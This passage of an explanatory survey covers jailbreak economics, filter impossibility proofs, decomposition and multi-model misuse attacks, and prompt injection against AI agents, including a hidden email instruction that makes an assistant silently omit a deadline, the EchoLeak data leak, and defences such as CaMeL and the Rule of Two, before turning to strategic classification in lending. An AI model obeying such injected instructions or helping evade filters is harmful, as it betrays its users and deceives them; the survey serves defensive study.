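Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, just as padding in spam weakened the sales pitch until spammers made the padding invisible. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two jailbreaks and a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74% right without a jailbreak, 49% with one jailbreak and 32% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, since each question had four choices.

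A safeguard can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the model less useful to an attacker than a textbook, another model or an expert accomplice. The safeguard also gives the developer time to find jailbreaks first and repair the filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) relies on this argument. It concedes that no model is likely to be fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks take a lot of effort and to add further defences behind the filters, such as a later search for patterns of misuse.

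The argument has limits. Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do the work of finding it, and others can then copy it until the developer notices. Some attackers also have large resources. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. If one success could cause an epidemic, making success harder delays some attackers but may not stop the most dangerous ones.

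### Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why a chat model's harmful answers are harder to study than an image classifier's mistakes. Researchers limited the image attacker to small pixel changes, but a chat user can type anything. A computer can count how often a classifier reads a 3 as a 7, but nobody has a formula for harm that an attack or a proof could use. Even people struggle to judge harm, since a layperson can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

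Researchers often use a language model to judge whether answers are harmful. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack that fools the chat model can also fool the judge, and a defence that uses the same judge as its filter automatically gets a perfect score. Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view that jailbreaks may in principle be the simpler problem, because a chat model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier has to recognise every category correctly.

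Fable 5 went offline within days of its release because of a dispute over what counts as a serious jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It argued that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also rejected a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information.

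Anthropic has an interest in a narrow definition, so an agreed scale would help. Anthropic has drafted one with partner companies that rates hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would now rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The same answer can therefore be dangerous one year and harmless a few years later, whereas a misread digit is always an error.

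### Why a weaker filter must miss something

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, some filters could not enforce it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters with less computing power than the model they guard.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that reading it requires a certain amount of computation. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter can't reliably distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, because doing so would provide a shortcut through the puzzle, which the hardness assumption rules out. The filter therefore has to let some harmful prompts through or block some harmless ones.

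The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that every chat model would solve such a puzzle and act on the result. It also doesn't establish how often a filter will fail against the prompts people actually write, and a filter that misses a few elaborate prompts may still stop nearly every real attacker.

This argument about prompts doesn't cover developers who use a filter as powerful as the model, if they can afford it, or who inspect the answer, although Ball and colleagues prove limits on some output filters as well. They conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. Cunningham and colleagues' probe works inside the model, whose activations may reveal what a puzzle contained once the model has solved it. That is a good reason to study probes, but nobody has proved that they catch every such case.

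### Harmless answers that add up

Even a filter that classified every individual answer correctly would miss a harmful project whose steps are each harmless. Someone planning an attack can ask a series of ordinary questions about chemistry or programming and combine the answers.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that tests should measure how much an attacker learns from all of a model's answers combined. For illustration, if each answer could raise the attacker's odds of working out a dangerous fact by up to 10%, fifty answers could raise them by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits the total information leaked must also make the model less useful, because honest users need many of the same facts.

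The attacker can also use more than one model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with few safeguards. Together the models produced hacking scripts and other harmful material much more often than either did alone. The strong model never had to produce anything harmful, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

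Later proposals assess several requests together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) uses a small model to reassess the whole series of requests each time the user adds one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides tests for defences that keep a record of what a user asked in earlier conversations. Such a record has to cover a long period to be useful, which means storing a lot of information about honest users.

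Providers can also check the person instead of the request. Anthropic gives verified life scientists access to models with looser biology filters, so it can keep the filters strict for unverified users. But neither method works well against someone who spreads innocent-looking questions over several accounts or companies, since no single provider would see enough of them to notice the plan.

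## Agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an inbox, a browser or a code editor. Its user may be honest, but the agent also reads text that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

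Engineers have dealt with a similar attack on databases for nearly 30 years. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's surname and pastes the answer into a command that looks up customers with that name. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by another command may get the database to run that command too, which could delete every record. Engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands.

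The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's answer separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor typed as a name.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that have made SQL injection rare. A model that reads an attacker's email receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. The model will usually do so, but nothing enforces this boundary the way a database enforces the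 one between a query and its data.

In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an attacker can trick it into using authority that the attacker lacks, and they can usually fix such a program. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will find a complete fix, though the article doesn't prove that one is impossible. David C advises designers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

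### How one email causes a missed deadline

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an attack that steals nothing. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A designer could intervene at every step:

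1. The marketing email arrives. The mail provider can filter it out, or the designer can let the assistant read only mail from known senders.
2. The assistant fetches the inbox, and the attacker's text enters the model's input. The designer can mark it as outside text, scan it for instructions, or give it to a separate model that has no tools.
3. The model chooses its next action. The developer can train it to ignore instructions in emails.
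4. The assistant marks the deadline message as read. The designer can withhold this power, since checking for urgent mail only requires reading, or have ordinary software ask the user first.
5. The assistant writes its summary. Software outside the model can list every change the assistant made, so that the user notices the marked message.

Scanning and training work only if a model judges the attacker's text correctly. Withholding permission to mark messages prevents the assistant from marking them even if the attacker controls the model completely. But the attacker could still get the assistant to leave the deadline out of its summary, because that requires no special permission.

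### Eight defences and a tuned attack

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences meant to keep agents from obeying injected instructions. Some tried to detect attacks. Others warned the model, put markers around outside text, paraphrased that text, or repeated the user's request after it. One fine-tuned the model on examples of agents resisting attacks.

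In 100 test cases, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time against an agent built on the small model Vicuna-7B. The best defence reduced this to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then added to each injection a string of text tuned against both the agent and its defence. Every defence then failed in more than half of the cases. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the tuned ones aimed at this agent.

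The tuning required the models' weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial agents. But in the 2025 retest of twelve defences, attacks found by trial and error succeeded at similar rates against larger models.

### What more rounds give the attacker

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from several attempts. In each of their 21 scenarios, an agent has a task and a rule it must not break, such as keeping a password secret. An attacking language model controls one piece of the agent's input, sees how the agent responds, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The agent starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests:

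| Defending model | Contests lost in the first round | Contests lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the abstract for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Extra attempts alone could explain much of the increase, since a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to 14% over 15 independent attempts. But in a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers also learned from earlier attempts. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the agent's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while one that made the same number of attempts without seeing them won none. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so longer contests would probably have produced more successful attacks.

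Remembering earlier rounds also helped the defender, reducing attackers' wins from 31 of 54 contests to 17 of 54. A mail assistant may not have this advantage, because an attacker can wait for a new session before sending the next email.

Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph to the agents' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. This reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270, but the effect varied by scenario. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, successes fell from 13 out of 45 to none. In the password scenario, the attacker succeeded 18 times out of 45 both with and without the paragraph.

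The agents in these contests only wrote down their decisions, and no software carried them out. Dziemian and colleagues tested agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In their public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger.

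### Results for newer models

Newer models resist injections much better in some settings. The following figures, which come from the developers' system cards, appeared in VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
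| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, per attempt | 3.77% |

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

A single figure can mislead a buyer because a model's resistance to attack can vary by task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a graphical interface. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages worked about 75 times as often, although the two tests used different attacks.

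### Attacks on real products

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security had found that a single email could make Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. The user's software would then load the image and send the information to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and said it had affected no customers.

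Superalign describes a demonstration in which PromptArmor researchers used hidden text in an innocent-looking file to get Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to send out private data. Cowork ran in a sandbox that limited which outside services it could contact, but the data left through a service on the approved list.

### Limiting what the agent can do

In both cases, the attacker fooled the model, and the software around it let the data out. Designers can fix that software even if they can't make the model reliable. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), instructions alone are "a weak defense", and companies should ensure that untrusted content can't authorise sensitive actions.

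In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions for the agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. If the repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose code but not merge it, the attack may waste time but won't reach the finished product.

While an agent processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person, according to a rule David C passes on from an online discussion. A stranger can't mark messages in your inbox as read, so an assistant shouldn't be able to do so while reading a stranger's email.

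### CaMeL

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between a model that makes decisions and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program to carry out the request.
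2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in named variables, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs to extract or summarise something from outside text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
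5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the designer's policies. For example, it may refuse to email private data to someone who has no right to read it.

For the request to check for urgent emails, the privileged model might write this program:

```
emails = get_unread_emails()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the urgent emails", emails)
show_to_user(summary)
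```

CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions that the program contains. This program has no step that marks messages as read, so no email can make the agent mark them. If a program contains a choice, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", outside text can influence which branch runs but can't add one.

Outside text can also corrupt the values. Here the quarantined model might follow instructions in the marketing email and leave the deadline out of the summary. The program could prevent this by running the model on each email separately and accepting only "urgent" or "not urgent" as output. Instructions in the marketing email could still get it listed as urgent, but they couldn't hide another message.

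Policies are needed when a corrupted value could do serious damage. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the client named in some meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't change the plan, but can replace the client's address with their own. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can make it ask the user before sending the report.

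### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

The privileged model has to plan the program before it receives any data, so the agent can't adapt to unexpected content. If one file refers the reader to a second file for the figures, a program with no step for opening the second file will fail.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, each shared among several agents. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write plans that anticipate more. The tests used no policies to block suspicious tool calls, so a system that has them could fail more tasks.

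Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts the user's request. A user who copies text from an attacker's web page into the request therefore lets the attacker influence the plan. CaMeL also doesn't check the final answer, so an attacker's advice could reach the user. CaMeL needs roughly twice as many model calls, and users who have to approve many actions may stop reading the warnings.

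Side channels are another gap. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns the number, much as Kocher learned keys from running times. The interpreter also does not track some indirect influences. If a program sets a variable only when an email contains a certain word, the interpreter might still treat the variable as trusted when the word is absent.

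CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants' details from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email those details to an outside address. A coordinating agent pastes the summary, including the attacker's instruction, into its request to a third agent. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it plans both the Slack message and the attacker's email.

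The multi-CaMeL defence separates instructions from outside data, much as a parameterised query does. The coordinating agent sends its instruction through one channel and the data through another, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Against GPT-4.1, 36.1% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

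### Patterns and a rule of two

CaMeL is one of several designs that restrict an agent once it has read untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, compare six:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing through outside text |
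| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and gives a restricted answer | Distort the answer about their own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads; the planner handles results only by name | Corrupt the results |
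| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the results or steer a choice in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Context minimisation is meant to guard against malicious requests, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales bot into a large discount. The other patterns mainly protect against outside text. Of these, the ones that leave an attacker fewer options also suit fewer tasks. A fixed list of links is enough for a customer service bot but not for a programming assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

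Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply to an existing agent. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change things or communicate with the outside world

An email assistant can leak the inbox to anyone who sends it the right message if it reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data, and can write to unfamiliar addresses. The designer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real user data, or require approval before it writes to an unfamiliar address.

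Meta warns that users may approve actions blindly and that the rule doesn't cover less serious results, such as false information in the agent's answer. Those results can be serious. An assistant that can read the inbox but can't change anything satisfies the rule, yet it could leave out the contract deadline.

### Whether training and monitoring are enough

Developers have some reason to doubt that they need such restrictions. GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted all 949 attacks by Peters-Gill and colleagues, so in that test CaMeL could only have reduced the number of tasks the model completed. Real attackers usually know less about the agent than contest participants do, and failed tool calls can alert a monitoring team while an attacker is still practising. Attacks also transfer poorly between models. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model, but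 only 12% worked on a different one. Training also protects agents whose work nobody can plan in advance, such as those doing open-ended web research.

The zero for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence, though. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

An attacker can also practise where the victim's monitoring team can't see it, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Someone targeting a popular assistant could subscribe to it, email themselves attacks until one works, and then send that one to other users. The 67% replay rate suggests it would often work again.

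Monitoring may also detect an attack too late, since nobody can recall a confidential file once the agent has sent it. Most of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest had to leave no sign in the agent's answer, so users who read only the answer would have missed them.

Training and monitoring may be enough for an agent that only drafts text for a person to check, because a rare failure does little harm. An agent that can pay invoices or send files needs limits that still hold when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Those limits also contain the damage if the agent breaks rules when no attacker is involved.

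## Applicants who adapt to a scoring rule

Most people who adapt to a scoring rule only want a loan, a university place or a better position in search results, and the institution is often willing to give it to them. They differ from people who write injected instructions or poisoned documents, who want a system to fail. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) applied the leader-follower game to scoring rules in *Strategic Classification*. They rejected the zero-sum games of early spam research because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college.

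Their opening example is a school that finds children from homes with many books do better. If the school counts books when it admits students, parents can buy an attic full of unread ones. They break no rule, but the school can no longer tell much about a child from the number of books.

### Jury and Contestant

Hardt and colleagues call the institution Jury and the applicant Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant, who has features x, changes them only if this costs less than 2. Jury expects this and chooses f to maximise

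Pr[ f(Δ(x)) = h(x) ]

Δ(x) is the features after Contestant changes them, and h(x) is the correct decision for the original features. The model therefore assumes that nothing applicants do makes them more deserving.

Finding even a nearly optimal f is NP-hard in general. Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm for "separable" costs, where each set of features has something like a price. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50.

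### A lender raises the bar

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700, and before anyone adapts, those at 600 or above would repay and the rest would not. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 0.1 without making repayment more likely. An applicant will therefore add at most ten points. If those who would only break even go ahead, everyone from 590 up can reach 600.

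The lender can restore accuracy by raising the bar to 610, which only people who started at 600 or above can reach without spending more than the approval is worth. But a qualified applicant at 600 now has to spend 10 × 0.1 = 1, the full value of the approval, to get it.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the least that a qualified person has to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people:

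burden(f) = E[ min cost(x, x′) over every x′ that f accepts | y = 1 ]

With the bar at 610, a tenth of the qualified applicants start below it and need five more points on average to reach it, so the burden is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

| Bar | Lowest original score that gets in | Lender's mistakes | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 590 | Approves 590–599 | 0 |
| 605 | 595 | Approves 595–599 | 0.0125 |
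| 610 | 600 | None | 0.05 |
| 620 | 610 | Rejects 600–609 | 0.2 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever it costs more to look like a safer applicant. Any bar that is more accurate than the one the lender would choose if nobody adapted also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate bar, here 610, has the highest burden of any worth considering, because a higher bar would be worse for both the lender and applicants.

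Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a standard between strict and lenient. An aid agency that demands a lot of evidence after a natural disaster burdens people who are least able to bear it, but if it demands too little, false claims use up the aid. Institutions can't choose a standard by this burden alone, because it only measures the effect on qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a loan can do lasting harm to someone who then defaults.

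### When one group pays more per point

Suppose a second group of applicants has the same scores and repays just as reliably, but raising a score costs its members 0.2 per point, perhaps because they have less spare income or know less about how scores work. They will raise their scores by at most five points. With the bar at 610, qualified members who start between 600 and 604 give up, and the group's burden is 0.10 instead of 0.05.

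If one group's costs are κ times the other's, the difference between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the lower burden, so raising the bar widens the gap. A compromise bar can also favour the lower-cost group in two ways. With the bar at 607, the lender wrongly approves members of that group who started between 597 and 599, and wrongly rejects members of the higher-cost group who started at 600 or 601.

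Raising the score cutoff can widen the gap between groups in what creditworthy applicants must spend to qualify, even if each point costs everyone the same. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Creditworthy Black applicants are therefore more likely to start below the cutoff, and to start further below it. The data don't show what people spend on raising their scores, so the size of the gap depends on the costs the researchers assumed.

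### Gaming and improving

An applicant can raise their credit score by opening accounts they don't need or by paying off debt. Paying off debt may also make them more likely to repay the next loan. A model that treats every change as an attack can't distinguish between these two changes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, separate what people do from what the institution can see. In their main example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers. The teacher sees only the two marks and chooses how much each counts towards the grade. Suppose an hour's effort has these effects:

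| Activity | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and an hour of studying adds 2, so the student cheats. If test and homework count equally, an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5 points, so the student does better by studying. Studying is the better choice whenever the test's weight is between a third and two thirds.

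If cheating and copying instead earn 5 points an hour, half an hour of each adds 2.5 points to both marks, more than an hour of studying adds to either. The teacher sees only the marks, so no grading rule that rewards higher marks can make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever this kind of substitution isn't possible, some weighted sum of the marks will get the student to study. So if no weights work, a more complicated formula won't help either, and the teacher has to change what the marks measure, for example by supervising the test.

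A badly chosen feature can lead people to act against their own interests. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare tool that counts a family's use of food stamps and public housing towards its risk score. Families might avoid help they need because using it would raise their score.

### Why the distinction needs causal knowledge

A teacher knows that studying helps students learn, but lenders and admissions officers often know only that a feature and an outcome have been correlated in the past. Suppose a school favors applicants who have many books at home. If books help children learn, the school may end up with better-prepared students. If educated parents buy more books and also help with homework, the rule will lead families to buy books without making their children better prepared. The school's old records could look the same in both cases. To find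 out which is true, someone could give books to randomly chosen families and see whether their children do better.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must also solve a causal problem of this kind. A lender can't avoid that problem by collecting more records of the same type or fitting them more accurately.

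A scoring rule can encourage people to improve only if they can change what it rewards. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) gives tax compliance as an example of behaviour that can respond to a classifier, and past criminal history as an example of something that can't. A score based on old convictions can't encourage anyone to improve their record, although it may still have predictive value.

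### Retraining until nothing changes

Instead of predicting how applicants will respond, a lender can wait for new data and retrain. Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction covers this approach, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of it. With D(θ) again standing for the data that result from deploying model θ, a model θ\* is performatively stable if

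θ\* minimises E over D(θ\*) of loss(θ)

A model is stable if retraining gives the same model again. In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the forecast of 72.2% was stable, while 75% was performatively optimal, meaning that it had the lowest error once its effect on the coin was counted.

The lender in the example can reach a stable point without considering applicants' motives. With the bar at 600, everyone who started between 590 and 600 now scores exactly 600. If each whole-number score started with the same number of applicants, ten in eleven of this group default, so the lender raises the bar to 601. Applicants adapt again, and the lender keeps raising the bar until it reaches 605, where six in eleven of the people exactly at the bar repay. A lender that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad then has no reason to move it.

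Every bar from 605 to 610 is stable, but only 610 avoids all mistakes. Retraining stops at the first stable bar it reaches, so the lender keeps approving unqualified applicants whose scores started between 595 and 599. Qualified applicants benefit because their burden is a quarter of what it would be at 610. Milli and colleagues prove that the stable bars form a range under fairly general conditions, and they treat the lower burden as a reason to choose a bar below the top of that range.

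According to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), most earlier studies let the institution and the applicants move only once each, so they provide little information about how the two sides adapt to each other over time.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested these ideas on people with money at stake. They know of no earlier field test of a rule trained to anticipate manipulation. Lenders in Kenya use apps to evaluate borrowers by how they use their phones, and the researchers built a similar app. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. The app paid cash instead. In some weeks, for example, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10,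 if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change by paying people randomly chosen amounts to do more or less of it. In their model, changing a behaviour by d units costs ½ · k · d², where k measures the difficulty. Someone who earns β per unit should therefore change it by β/k. With money measured in US cents, k was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls.

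High earners send fewer texts, so a standard algorithm deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. According to the model, a typical participant would respond by sending 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The researchers' alternative, trained to account for this response, deducted 0.107 cents per text, which should cut texts by only about 3 a week. It relied mainly on calls, which are harder to fake.

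Across all the traits the app tried to guess, the standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when participants didn't know the rule and 23% higher, at $4.64, when they did. The alternative rule's typical error was $4.13 when participants knew it, 9.3% above the standard rule's $3.78. For income alone, the difference in error between the two rules when participants knew them could easily have been due to chance.

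In simulations based on the same data, repeated retraining did almost as well as the alternative after about four rounds, then got worse. At predicting who had scored well on an intelligence test, it eventually did worse than a rule the researchers never retrained.

The experiment also supports Milli and colleagues' concern that adapting is harder for some people than for others. Participants at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

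### Do people know the rule and calculate correctly?

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies a key assumption in this field, that applicants know the classifier exactly. When Björkegren and colleagues hid the rule from participants, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, which is worse than guessing, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it. Most of the individual estimates were imprecise, so these percentages are only a rough guide. With the rule hidden, people who wanted to look like high earners seemed to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although neither change was statistically significant.

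Secrecy therefore protected the rule for a while, but real borrowers have longer to experiment and can share what they learn. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to work out how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy also gives an advantage to people with inside knowledge.

The disclosed rules in Kenya were unusually easy to follow. Each used at most three behaviours, and the app included a calculator that showed what different choices would earn. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) report in the study's online appendix that they rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. Applicants would probably respond less accurately to a credit model with hundreds of features, even if the lender published it.

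Applicants who know a scoring rule may still not find the best response to it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as the résumé and cover letter. They all saw how much each part counted. When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 people found a best answer. When the parts counted unequally, only 6 of 48 did, and most of the others gave too little time to the most important part. The participants earned nothing extra for a good answer, so people with a real application at stake might take more care.

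Ebrahimi and colleagues show that mistakes like these can also hurt the lender if many of the applicants who fall short are qualified, even though applicants who calculate badly are worse at gaming the rule. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term over-defence for cases where people adapt less than the lender expected. In the loan example, a bar of 610 shuts out people at 600 if they don't realise that they need to gain ten points, or find the effort too discouraging. Under-defence occurs when people adapt more than the lender expected. For example, someone at 585 who badly overestimates the value of a loan might spend 2.5 to reach 610. The paper's evidence comes from theory and simulations, so it doesn't show how common either failure is.

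The Kenyan results suggest that designers don't need exact calculations. Much of the alternative rule's advantage came from allowing for unpredictable differences in how strongly people respond. Without this variation, the model predicted a disclosed rule's errors no better than assuming that nobody would adapt. Designers therefore need to know roughly which behaviours are easy to change and how much people's responses differ, and they can measure both.

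### Who counts as the attacker

Security researchers usually use "attacker" to mean anyone who makes a classifier fail. The term covers both the banned visitor in Gilmer and colleagues' example, who wears a disguise to get past face recognition, and a dissident who wears the same disguise to get past a police camera. Albert, Penney and colleagues argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that defences against such attacks can help governments suppress dissent, and point out that some attacks serve the public. For example, an attack that reveals whether a model was trained on someone's data may be that person's only way to find out.

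One reply is that the mathematics doesn't depend on who is right. The worst-case objective covers every permitted change to an image, regardless of who makes it or why. A protester can use it to design a disguise, and an auditor can use it to measure how often a police system misidentifies people. On this view, "attacker" just means the player who responds to the classifier.

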